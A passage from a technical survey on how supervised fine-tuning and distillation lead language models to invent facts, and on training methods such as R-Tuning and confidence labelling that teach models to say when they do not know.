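The unsupported claims are calculated from the other columns. When the training answers left out what the model could not recall, it made over three-quarters fewer false or unsupported claims, but it also refused half of the requests and made half as many supported claims. Refusals in the training data may explain part of this effect, because the rewriting model could replace an answer with a refusal if too little of it was left. UNIT-cut, the cleaner comparison, removed about a third of the unsupported claims with almost no loss of supported ones and no increase in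 refusals. Both results fit Schulman's prediction that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up. They also show that choosing better answers to imitate reduces the problem, although nearly half of the claims in the best case were still unsupported.

### Imitating a stronger model's answers

Schulman and Goldberg expected the same problem to appear when a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one that knows more. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. A test of factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, gave a different picture:

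| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 similar questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. Imitating its conversations made the models less accurate, but the share of their outputs that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as for ChatGPT. In one example, the imitator explained a machine-learning method in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got everything wrong. Raters without expert knowledge easily miss such errors.

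This looks like what Schulman predicted, but the study does not isolate his mechanism. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the difference between chatty training data and short factual questions. They did not sort the questions by what each model knew or count how often the imitators could have abstained. The last row of the table even seems to be evidence against his mechanism, since ChatGPT's answers to factual questions must have included many facts that LLaMA lacked, yet training on them raised accuracy. However, the models were trained on the data for only one pass, and the experiments on PaLM 2-S suggest that unknown facts do little damage before a model has memorized them.

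*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation and incorrectly afterwards. On factual questions, the most common problem was that the teachers had become overconfident through RL and the students learned this overconfidence by imitating them. The right answer often still appeared among 16 samples from the student but was no longer the most frequent one.

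Distillation can also make a student model recall fewer facts without making it more confident. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) studied students trained to match the teacher's full token probabilities. When the teacher was unsure of a fact, it gave the correct token less probability, so the student got a weaker signal than ordinary text would provide and recalled fewer such facts. Matching probabilities does show the student how uncertain the teacher is, which a single written answer does not. But according to *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), the student's uncertainty can still differ from the teacher's.

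If the gap in knowledge is the cause, a teacher only slightly ahead of its student should do less harm than a much stronger one. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) cites distillation research that recommends such a teacher, but for improving the student's general ability, not specifically its honesty about what it knows. A direct test would count how often students of weaker and stronger teachers invent answers to questions that their teacher can answer but they cannot.

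## How imitation errors build up over long outputs

Most of the experiments on unfamiliar facts used answers of a few words. Chatbots often write thousands of tokens, predicting each one from those before it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, the earlier tokens come from the training document. When the model generates text, the earlier tokens are its own, and they may contain mistakes that no writer in the training data made. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to earlier tokens written by other people.

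Exposure bias is separate from the knowledge gap that Gao described. A model could know everything its demonstrators knew and still become unreliable if one mistake puts it in a situation the training data do not cover.

### The classical bound and DAgger

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound. Suppose a learner picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator encounters, and a task takes $T$ steps. If the learner only ever met those situations, it would make $\epsilon T$ mistakes on average. But its first mistake may lead somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$ steps, so the expected total is at most

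$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of $T$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total cost of a task in which each step costs between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The demonstrator's policy is $\pi^*$, and the learner's is $\hat\pi$.

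The total number of errors can grow quadratically with the length of the output. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which this happens. Its formula also fits a model that tracks whether a lamp is on or off as someone keeps pressing the switch. The model errs 1% of the time when it is given the lamp's true previous state. When it relies on its own previous output instead, it stays wrong after an error until another error cancels the first.

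| Presses | Expected errors, given the true previous state | Expected errors, using its own previous output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 |

Going from 10 presses to 100 multiplies the number of errors by 55. After that the growth slows, because even a model that has completely lost track is right half the time.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

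1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task. In early rounds, the demonstrator may take over some of the steps.
3. For every situation that came up, the demonstrator says what they would have done.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies learned along the way satisfies

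$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the situations met over $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can steer back, so $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If the car has gone over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is again quadratic.

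In tests on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger did better than earlier methods. Ortega and colleagues proposed a remedy for self-delusion that relies on the same kind of data as DAgger, in which the expert shows what they would do after the model's own actions.

### LeCun's argument that long answers must fail

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned compounding errors into an argument against language models in general. On a slide for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defines $e$ as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

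$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is correct 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that models generating text token by token are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

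*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra of LeCun's argument but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman.

The assumption that errors are independent matters less than the assumption that the error rate is constant. For any model, the probability of a correct answer is the product of the terms $1 - e_t$, where $e_t$ is the chance that token $t$ rules out a correct answer when the earlier tokens have not. LeCun's formula follows only if $e_t$ is the same at every position. If 3 tokens in a 100-token answer each carry a 1% risk and the rest carry none, the answer is correct 97% of the time. *Behavior Cloning is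 Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that a few "forking" tokens can determine which line of reasoning a model follows, so the risk may well be this uneven.

Recovery changes the result even more. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token and, once off track, returns with probability 0.1. It will be on track about 91% of the time after both 100 and 1,000 tokens. If only the final answer has to be right, a model can recover when it detects a mistake in its working and redoes the calculation. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made the related objection that text unlike anything in the training data can still be coherent and true.

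Some evidence on current models conflicts with the formula. If $e$ were fixed, generating more text before an answer could only make errors more likely. Yet the models that Calderon and colleagues tested recalled more facts when they could generate intermediate text first. This does not show that the models corrected mistakes, since the extra text may have helped them find the answer. Miranda proposes a more direct test, which is to check whether a mathematical model with recoverable errors fits the data better than $(1-e)^n$.

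LeCun's argument is most convincing for a series of separate facts that the model cannot check. If each of 20 claims in a biography independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole biography has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. The model cannot correct an invented birthday later in the text, because it has no other information about the date. But the same calculation applies to a careful human author, and the expected share of wrong claims stays at 5% however long the biography gets. Whether a reader can use such a text depends on whether it marks the doubtful claims.

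### Why log loss can prevent the decay

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given. But longer demonstrations also contain more information, which might allow the learner to reach a lower error rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that this happens when the learner minimizes log loss, as language models do in pretraining and SFT. Take $n$ demonstrations by someone who always acts the same way in the same situation. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

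$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ stands for reward, whereas Ross and colleagues used it for cost. $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The formula does not include the length of the output, so with $R = 1$, a million policies, $\delta = 0.01$ and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.015 whether each demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand.

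The absence of length depends on three conditions:

- The set of policies must include the demonstrator's own, a condition called realizability.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range, as when a grader marks a whole solution right or wrong. If each of $H$ steps can earn a reward of 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows in proportion to length.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with length as well, and the quadratic growth returns when every step earns a reward.

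The proof treats each output as a whole. Log loss summed over all steps is the negative log probability of the entire demonstration, so minimizing it makes the learner's complete outputs resemble the demonstrator's. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator's choices at least once. The two are in identical situations until the first departure, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is acting, and data from the demonstrator's situations are enough to bound it. The loss is at most $R$ even if everything goes wrong after a departure, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$. Foster and colleagues bound $\rho$ using the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

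In LeCun's terms, if the probability of any departure stays below a fixed limit, the average error rate per token, $e$, has to fall as the demonstrations get longer. If $e = c/n$, where $c$ is a constant and $n$ is the number of tokens, $(1-e)^n$ stays close to $\exp(-c)$ and does not decay. This applies to outputs of the length the learner was trained on, so a model trained on short answers has no such guarantee for long ones.

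Foster and colleagues also proved that no imitation method can improve on this result in general for problems in which every step earns a reward, even if the method can consult the demonstrator during training and mistakes are easy to repair. DAgger can still help in particular cases, such as when each step has its own policy.

Human writers may respond differently to the same prompt, so the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. It still doesn't grow with output length if the total reward is bounded, but if every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

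In experiments with a simulated walking robot, the learner's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer, and in the Atari game *BeamRider* it shrank slightly. Small language-generation tests gave similar but less clear results.

The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for arbitrary facts. If each of $N$ people could have been born on any of 365 dates, there are $365^N$ possible policies, and $\ln|\Pi|$ is about $5.9N$. Even ignoring $\delta$, the bound on the shortfall drops below 1 only with more than 47 demonstrations per person. So imitation can work for long outputs under Foster and colleagues' conditions, but the model may still make up people's birthdays.

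### On-policy distillation

For a language model, DAgger would require someone to read the model's faulty drafts and say which token they would have written at every point. Another language model can do this cheaply. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, describe the resulting method, on-policy distillation, which trains a student model with feedback from a teacher model:

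1. The student receives a prompt and generates an answer of its own.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the student's answer, and computes how probable each of the student's tokens is, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's.
4. An update makes the student's tokens less probable where the teacher would rarely have written them, and more probable where the teacher favors them more than the student does.
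5. The updated student generates new answers, and the process repeats.

The usual objective is to minimize the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average over answers $y$ that the student $\pi$ generates:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^e(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right]$$

Here $\pi^e$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$. SFT trains the student only on text the teacher wrote, so the student never sees what the teacher would do after one of the student's mistakes. The self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to reduce forgetting also compares probabilities, but on fixed training answers.

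On-policy distillation resembles RL, but uses the teacher's log probability as the reward. This measures how likely the teacher would be to write the student's answer, not whether the answer is correct. The method needs no answer key or judge, so it is still a form of imitation.

### Noisy demonstrators

On-policy distillation often outperforms SFT in practice, although Foster and colleagues' theorem suggests it should have no general advantage. Two papers from June 2026 explain this discrepancy by dropping different assumptions.

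Sriraman and colleagues assume that the demonstrator makes random mistakes. At every step, it follows a good policy $\pi^*$ with probability $1 - \eta$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1 - \eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

The learner aims to do as well as the clean policy $\pi^*$. If it has only recordings, any remaining error in imitating the noisy demonstrator can become larger by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ when measured against the clean policy, where $H$ is the length of the output. Sriraman and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$. The growth occurs because a recording of $H$ steps contains no noise with probability $(1-\eta)^H$, which is LeCun's formula applied to the demonstrator. With $\eta = 0.2$ and $H = 31$, only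 about one recording in 1,000 is clean, and after a mistake the rest of the recording may show nothing useful.

If the noisy demonstrator instead gives feedback on the learner's own outputs, a mistake spoils one piece of feedback without changing what happens next. The factor is then about $(1-\eta)^{-2}$, or 1.6 in the same example, compared with about 1,580 for recordings. This holds under a condition on the noise that deterministic policies always meet. Without that condition, the amount of feedback needed grows only polynomially with output length. When the noise is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues have a guarantee only for deterministic demonstrators, and only if the noise is limited in amount and not concentrated on any one wrong action.

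NAIL is a variant of on-policy distillation in which the student always writes its most probable token. Standard on-policy distillation samples tokens at random, which can introduce mistakes. The first test task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out intermediate results. A noisy teacher corrupted each token with probability 0.2 and wrote only random tokens after its first error. With this teacher, NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and standard on-policy distillation had learned nothing after more than a million interactions. With a clean teacher, most methods worked, and SFT learned fastest.

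The second task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher and a 270-million-parameter student. The researchers made the teacher noisy by sampling at a temperature of 4, which cut its accuracy from 59.9% to zero. The student still learned something with one version of NAIL, but every other method failed. Learning was possible because temperature does not change which token is most probable, so the teacher's most probable token can still be the right one even when every solution it samples is wrong.

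These conditions are extreme, much harsher than the occasional typo in human text. They show that recordings can be useless when feedback on the student's outputs still works. But standard on-policy distillation failed in both noisy tests, so using the student's own outputs was not enough alone.

### Demonstrators the learner cannot represent

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption of realizability, but first they tested a case where it holds. They trained a model with RL, then used it as the teacher for a copy of the model from before RL. Because the two had the same architecture, the student could in principle become identical to the teacher. On arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, SFT on the teacher's answers matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster.

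SFT fell well short when the demonstrations came from outside the student's model family. This happened on GSM8K, for example, where the outside teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, solves over 95% of the problems. Sriraman and colleagues treat it as established that on-policy distillation beats SFT even when teacher and student share an architecture, and they attribute this to noise, but Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage in the cases they tested. In the noise study's clean GSM8K result, every on-policy method beat SFT. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account because that student was much smaller than its teacher.

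Their theory treats a complete answer as a single action, so errors cannot build up over steps. Imagine a teacher that solves a problem with a two-line proof 99.9% of the time and with a long calculation otherwise. If the student can only learn the calculation, 999 of every 1,000 demonstrations are useless to it. Zhang and colleagues measure this mismatch with

$$C = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi^e(y \mid x)}$$

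where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy the student can represent. Here $C$ is 1,000. They prove that for any method that learns only from $N$ recorded answers, there are problems on which the student's expected success rate falls short by at least something of the order of

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{C \ln|\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

even though the teacher is always right and some policy available to the student is too.

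On-policy distillation avoids this bottleneck because the student can try the calculation itself and learn from the probability the teacher assigns to its attempt. But the teacher's signal has to track correctness. Zhang and colleagues split this signal into a part proportional to correctness, with weight $\alpha$, a part that depends only on the prompt, and a remainder that covers preferences such as brevity. Suppose the student comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value of the training objective, and the remainder favors it by at most $\delta$ over the student policy with the highest success rate. The student's success rate is then at most $(\varepsilon + \delta)/\alpha$ below that policy's. For example, a teacher's preference for short proofs does little harm if every good student needs long ones, because it then hardly affects the choice between good students.

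The choice of teacher affected accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Starting from the same student with 1.5 billion parameters, distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised average accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8%, while distillation from a DeepSeek teacher of the same size raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound was also tighter for the Skywork teacher. But computing the bound required trained students and the correct answers, so it does not yet help developers choose a teacher in advance.

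### What distillation can teach about the knowledge boundary

Neither June paper measured abstention, so we have to infer how on-policy distillation affects it from the training objective. Suppose a teacher assigns 98% probability to a person's correct birthday and splits the other 2% between "I don't know" and the 364 wrong dates. The student has not learned the date and cannot learn it. It can detect that the question is unfamiliar and adjust how often it abstains on such questions, but when it answers, it picks a date at random.

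| Teacher: "I don't know" | Teacher: all wrong dates together | Student abstains after SFT | Student abstains after on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 95% |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 5% |

After SFT, the student abstains as often as the teacher, which is the failure that Schulman and Goldberg predicted. In on-policy distillation, the student almost never writes the right date, so the 98% probability that the teacher assigns to it has little effect. The result depends instead on whether the teacher assigns a higher probability to "I don't know" than to a wrong date. The method can therefore teach a student to abstain on a question that the teacher would answer. But these small probabilities are by-products of the teacher's training, and a developer cannot assume they will favor abstention.

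The teacher's feedback also covers what the student writes after a wrong date. The student can learn to correct itself if the teacher tends to follow a false date with a correction, but it learns to continue as though the date were true if the teacher tends to do so. Zhang and colleagues warn that a teacher's feedback can be unreliable on text it would rarely write itself, and a student's mistakes are often such text.

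The method works worst when the student can correctly answer a question that the teacher cannot. Suppose the answer is a date, and the teacher assigns 98% probability to "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over all dates. The correct date then gets about 0.005%, the same as any wrong date, so training pushes the student away from its correct answer and towards "I don't know". Likewise, if the teacher assigns high probability to a wrong answer, training pushes the student towards it. To prevent this, the training signal would have to depend on whether the student's answer is right.

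## Supervised methods for teaching a model to say when it does not know

A developer can make the training signal depend on whether a model's own answers are right by testing the model before writing the training data. In the methods below, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, grade its replies, and use the grades to decide where the training data should include "I don't know" or a level of confidence. They then train the model with ordinary SFT.

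### R-Tuning on five questions

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed a procedure that researchers still use as a baseline:

1. Put every question in a training set to the model once, before fine-tuning.
2. Compare each reply with the answer key. If they match, the question goes into a "certain" set, and otherwise into an "uncertain" set.
3. Write a training text for each question. It consists of the question, the correct answer from the key, the prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and a reply to that prompt. The reply is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
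4. Fine-tune the model on these texts with the usual next-token loss, counting only the answer and the words about certainty.

After training, the model first answers a question, then receives the same prompt and completes "I am" with "sure" or "unsure". Here is the procedure on five questions, with invented replies:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's reply | End of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
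| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris | I am sure |
| What is the genre of Star Wars? | Sci-Fi | Sci-Fi | I am sure |
| Which company makes the Volvo B58? | Volvo | BMW | I am unsure |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Belmopan | I am unsure |
| Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | Oasis | Oasis (a lucky guess) | I am sure |

The last label is wrong because the model only guessed. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a quarter of blind guesses would end up in the certain set.

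For a question $x$ from the uncertain set with correct answer $a^*$, the loss has two parts:

$$-\ln p(a^* \mid x) \;-\; \ln p(\text{unsure} \mid x, a^*)$$

The first part, which trains the model on the answer, is the standard SFT loss. The model therefore still learns to output "Punta Gorda" without having known it, which is the kind of training Schulman warned about. The second part trains the model to attach a warning to the answer. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried a version that removes the first part by replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

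Every answer in the training texts is correct, so the model cannot learn to write "unsure" by spotting wrong answers and has to rely on something else, such as how hard or unfamiliar the question is. At test time, however, the prompt follows the model's own answer, which may well be wrong.

### How well R-Tuning worked on early Llama models

The researchers tested R-Tuning on three open models from 2023, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored each model by ranking its answers by confidence and computing average precision, which is 100% if every right answer ranks above every wrong one. If the ranking is random, average precision roughly equals the model's accuracy.

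The table shows the largest model's results on MMLU and ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. Training left out half of the subject areas in each dataset. The third column is for a way of labeling the data that needs fewer resources, and the last is for a model with standard SFT that answered each test question ten times.

| Test questions | Standard SFT | R-Tuning | R-Tuning, labels from agreement | Standard SFT, ten answers |
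|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 94.0% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 89.4% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 64.1% | 77.3% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 51.9% | 68.9% | 66.0% | 58.7% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 67.4% | 77.4% | 72.7% | 70.1% |

The gains were less consistent for smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse with R-Tuning than with standard SFT on new ParaRel subjects (74.6% against 78.1%). The 3-billion-parameter model scored about 25% on MMLU with either method, which is no better than random guessing, so it probably had little knowledge for the labels to mark.

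Labeling by agreement needs no answer key to sort the questions. The model answers each one ten times, and the researchers compute the entropy of its answers:

$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j \mid x) \ln p(a_j \mid x)$$

Here $p(a_j \mid x)$ is the share of the ten replies that give answer $a_j$. The entropy $u$ ranges from 0, when all ten agree, to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, when all ten differ. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the label "unsure". Like other methods that rely on repeated sampling, this one counts a wrong answer as knowledge if the model gives it consistently.

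In the last column, confidence is the agreement among ten answers to the test question itself. Surprisingly, the model that had learned to predict its uncertainty did better than this direct measurement while using only one answer per question. Zhang, Diao and colleagues hypothesize that learning to predict certainty also improves the model's internal representation of easy questions.

On three sets of questions with false premises or invented concepts, the 13-billion-parameter model declined 96–98% of the time after R-Tuning and 2–12% after standard SFT. But a model should decline every question in these sets, so a program that declined everything would get a perfect score.

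### Grading ten answers to each question

A test of honesty should also count the questions a model wrongly declines. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, did this with a 13-billion-parameter chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and compared several ways of turning the grades into training data:

- **Absolute:** If at least one of the ten answers is right, the training text is a right answer that the model itself gave. Otherwise it is an apology for not being able to answer.
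- **Confidence in words:** The data are the same, but each answer begins with a phrase stating how confident the model should be, based on its share of right answers.
- **Multisample:** Each question yields ten training examples, with every wrong answer replaced by an apology.

The first two columns of results below show useful and excessive caution separately. One gives the share of questions the model declined among those it failed before training and still did not answer correctly afterward. The other gives the share it declined among those it had answered correctly before training.

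| Method | Declined, of questions it could not answer | Declined, of questions it could answer | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits declining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Log loss helps explain why Multisample made the model more cautious than Absolute did. Suppose the model gets a question right in 3 of 10 attempts. Under Absolute, the training text is always an answer. Under Multisample, 3 of the texts are answers and 7 are apologies, so the loss is lowest when the model apologizes with probability 0.7. A model that always gives its most probable reply would then decline to answer. Absolute teaches the model to answer whenever it has about a 10% chance of being right, and Multisample moves that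 threshold closer to 50%.

The training carried over to other questions. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known about, it declined 86% after Multisample training and 80% after training with confidence in words. On 1,000 questions it was likely to know, it declined 9% and 4%. After Absolute training, it declined only 34% of the questions about the unknown papers, slightly more than the 29% it declined with prompting. GPT-4's ratings of the model's general helpfulness barely changed under the two better methods.

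### Putting a number on confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow its answers with a confidence such as "61%" (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, 2022). They chose arithmetic questions because GPT-3's abilities in arithmetic differ so much from a person's that copying human expressions of doubt would not make it calibrated.

They divided about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions into sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and format. The label for every question in sub-task $T$ was GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task:

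$$\hat p_T = \mathbb{E}_{q \in T}\left[\mathbb{1}(\text{GPT-3 answers } q \text{ correctly})\right]$$

This label can be wrong for individual questions. The paper gives the example of "10 × 10 = 100", which might get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 fails most multiplications of two-digit numbers.

The test used two new kinds of questions. Some asked for any one of several correct answers, such as a prime below 208, and GPT-3 got these right much more often than the training questions. The others involved multiplication and division. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

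| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the fine-tuned model | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer itself, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning on graded answers | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number for every question | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The model's stated confidence levels were clearly the best on the first kind of question, though still too low. On the second kind, they did no better than giving the same number for every question. Lin, Hilton and Evans considered supervised training less principled than RL with a proper scoring rule as the reward, but it was easier to do through OpenAI's interface.

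Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, graded each answer separately, so an easy multiplication no longer gets the label of a group of hard problems. They collected about 20,000 answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using questions from 16 datasets. They then fine-tuned each model to predict whether a given answer to a question was right, by training a small number of added parameters. The log loss suits this task because it is a proper scoring rule.

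One test of the method used MMLU questions without the answer options. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original predictions reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 29.9% to 10.8%. With or without the penalty, the model gave a right answer a higher confidence than a wrong one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

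### A sense of familiarity inside the model

A thousand examples cannot teach a model which of millions of facts it knows. They could be enough if the model already contains a signal of familiarity and fine-tuning only has to connect it to the words "I don't know". Consider a simplified model in which $f$ runs from 0 for an unfamiliar subject to 1 for a familiar one:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(b - w f), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

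Training only has to find two numbers, $b$ and $w$. With $b = 3$ and $w = 6$, the model abstains on 95% of unfamiliar subjects and 5% of familiar ones. If people write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know the answer, and their ignorance is unrelated to $f$, the log loss is lowest at $w = 0$. This matches what Kang and colleagues found with randomly placed labels.

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside models, has found signals of this kind. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal state into a small number of active components. Each component, called a feature, has its own direction in that state. The researchers asked the models for attributes of basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known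 if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

Some features in the middle layers were active almost exclusively on known names, and others on unknown ones, across all four types of name. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on "Turquoise Submarine".

To find out whether these features cause refusals, the researchers changed the internal state $x$ of the chat model while it processed a question:

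$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the direction of a feature and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of 100 questions, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom the model had previously declined to discuss. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's parameters made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

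In 2025, Anthropic researchers described on their Transformer Circuits Thread a mechanism that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide whether to answer. Features for the assistant role directly activate features for being unable to answer, so the model declines by default. Features for familiar names or known answers suppress that default.

A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact in question. The researchers found some evidence of this when they asked Claude to name a paper by a particular researcher. Claude recognized the name, which turned off its default of saying it does not know, and it invented a paper. The researchers say it is unclear whether the mechanism involves deeper knowledge of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the name.

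Neither study shows that SFT produced the connection between familiarity and refusal. Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the base model, so the familiarity features arise in pretraining, and later training seems to have linked them to refusals. Google's developers reported adding examples that encourage refusals, but the study compares a base model with a finished chat model, and the training between the two can include both SFT and RL. The account of Claude covers only the finished model. Claude's default refusal starts from features for the assistant role, which suggests that later training created the link but doesn't show which kind of training it was.

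### When the labels go out of date

An "I don't know" label is correct only for a particular model at a particular time. If a developer reuses the data for a more knowledgeable model, the labels will teach it to withhold answers it knows. New labels are fairly easy to produce for short questions. Yang and colleagues' method requires 80,000 short answers for 8,000 questions. Long texts take more work because a person or a program must check each claim.

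A harder problem is that the model changes while it trains on the labels. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *KARL* that labels fixed in advance cannot follow a model's changing abilities. Kaplan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a model forget facts, so a label of "sure" may become false during training. But that forgetting came from learning new facts, and Gekhman and colleagues found that writing "I don't know" for unknown facts prevented the loss of accuracy on attempted questions. Yang and colleagues' model also lost only 2.4 points of overall accuracy under Absolute, which suggests that it kept most of its knowledge.

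Developers can also retest the model and update the labels between rounds of training. Kapoor and colleagues expect that training one model to both answer and judge its answers would be difficult, because the correctness labels would change as it learned. They avoid this problem by leaving the answering model unchanged and using a fine-tuned copy only to judge its answers, which requires switching between two sets of parameters. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) examines how a model's prior knowledge can harm its calibration during fine-tuning and proposes a framework that calibrates in real time.

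Even for an unchanging model, the label depends on how many answers the developer samples. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$:

| Chance that one answer is right | Labeled as known after 1 answer | After 10 answers | After 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
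| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

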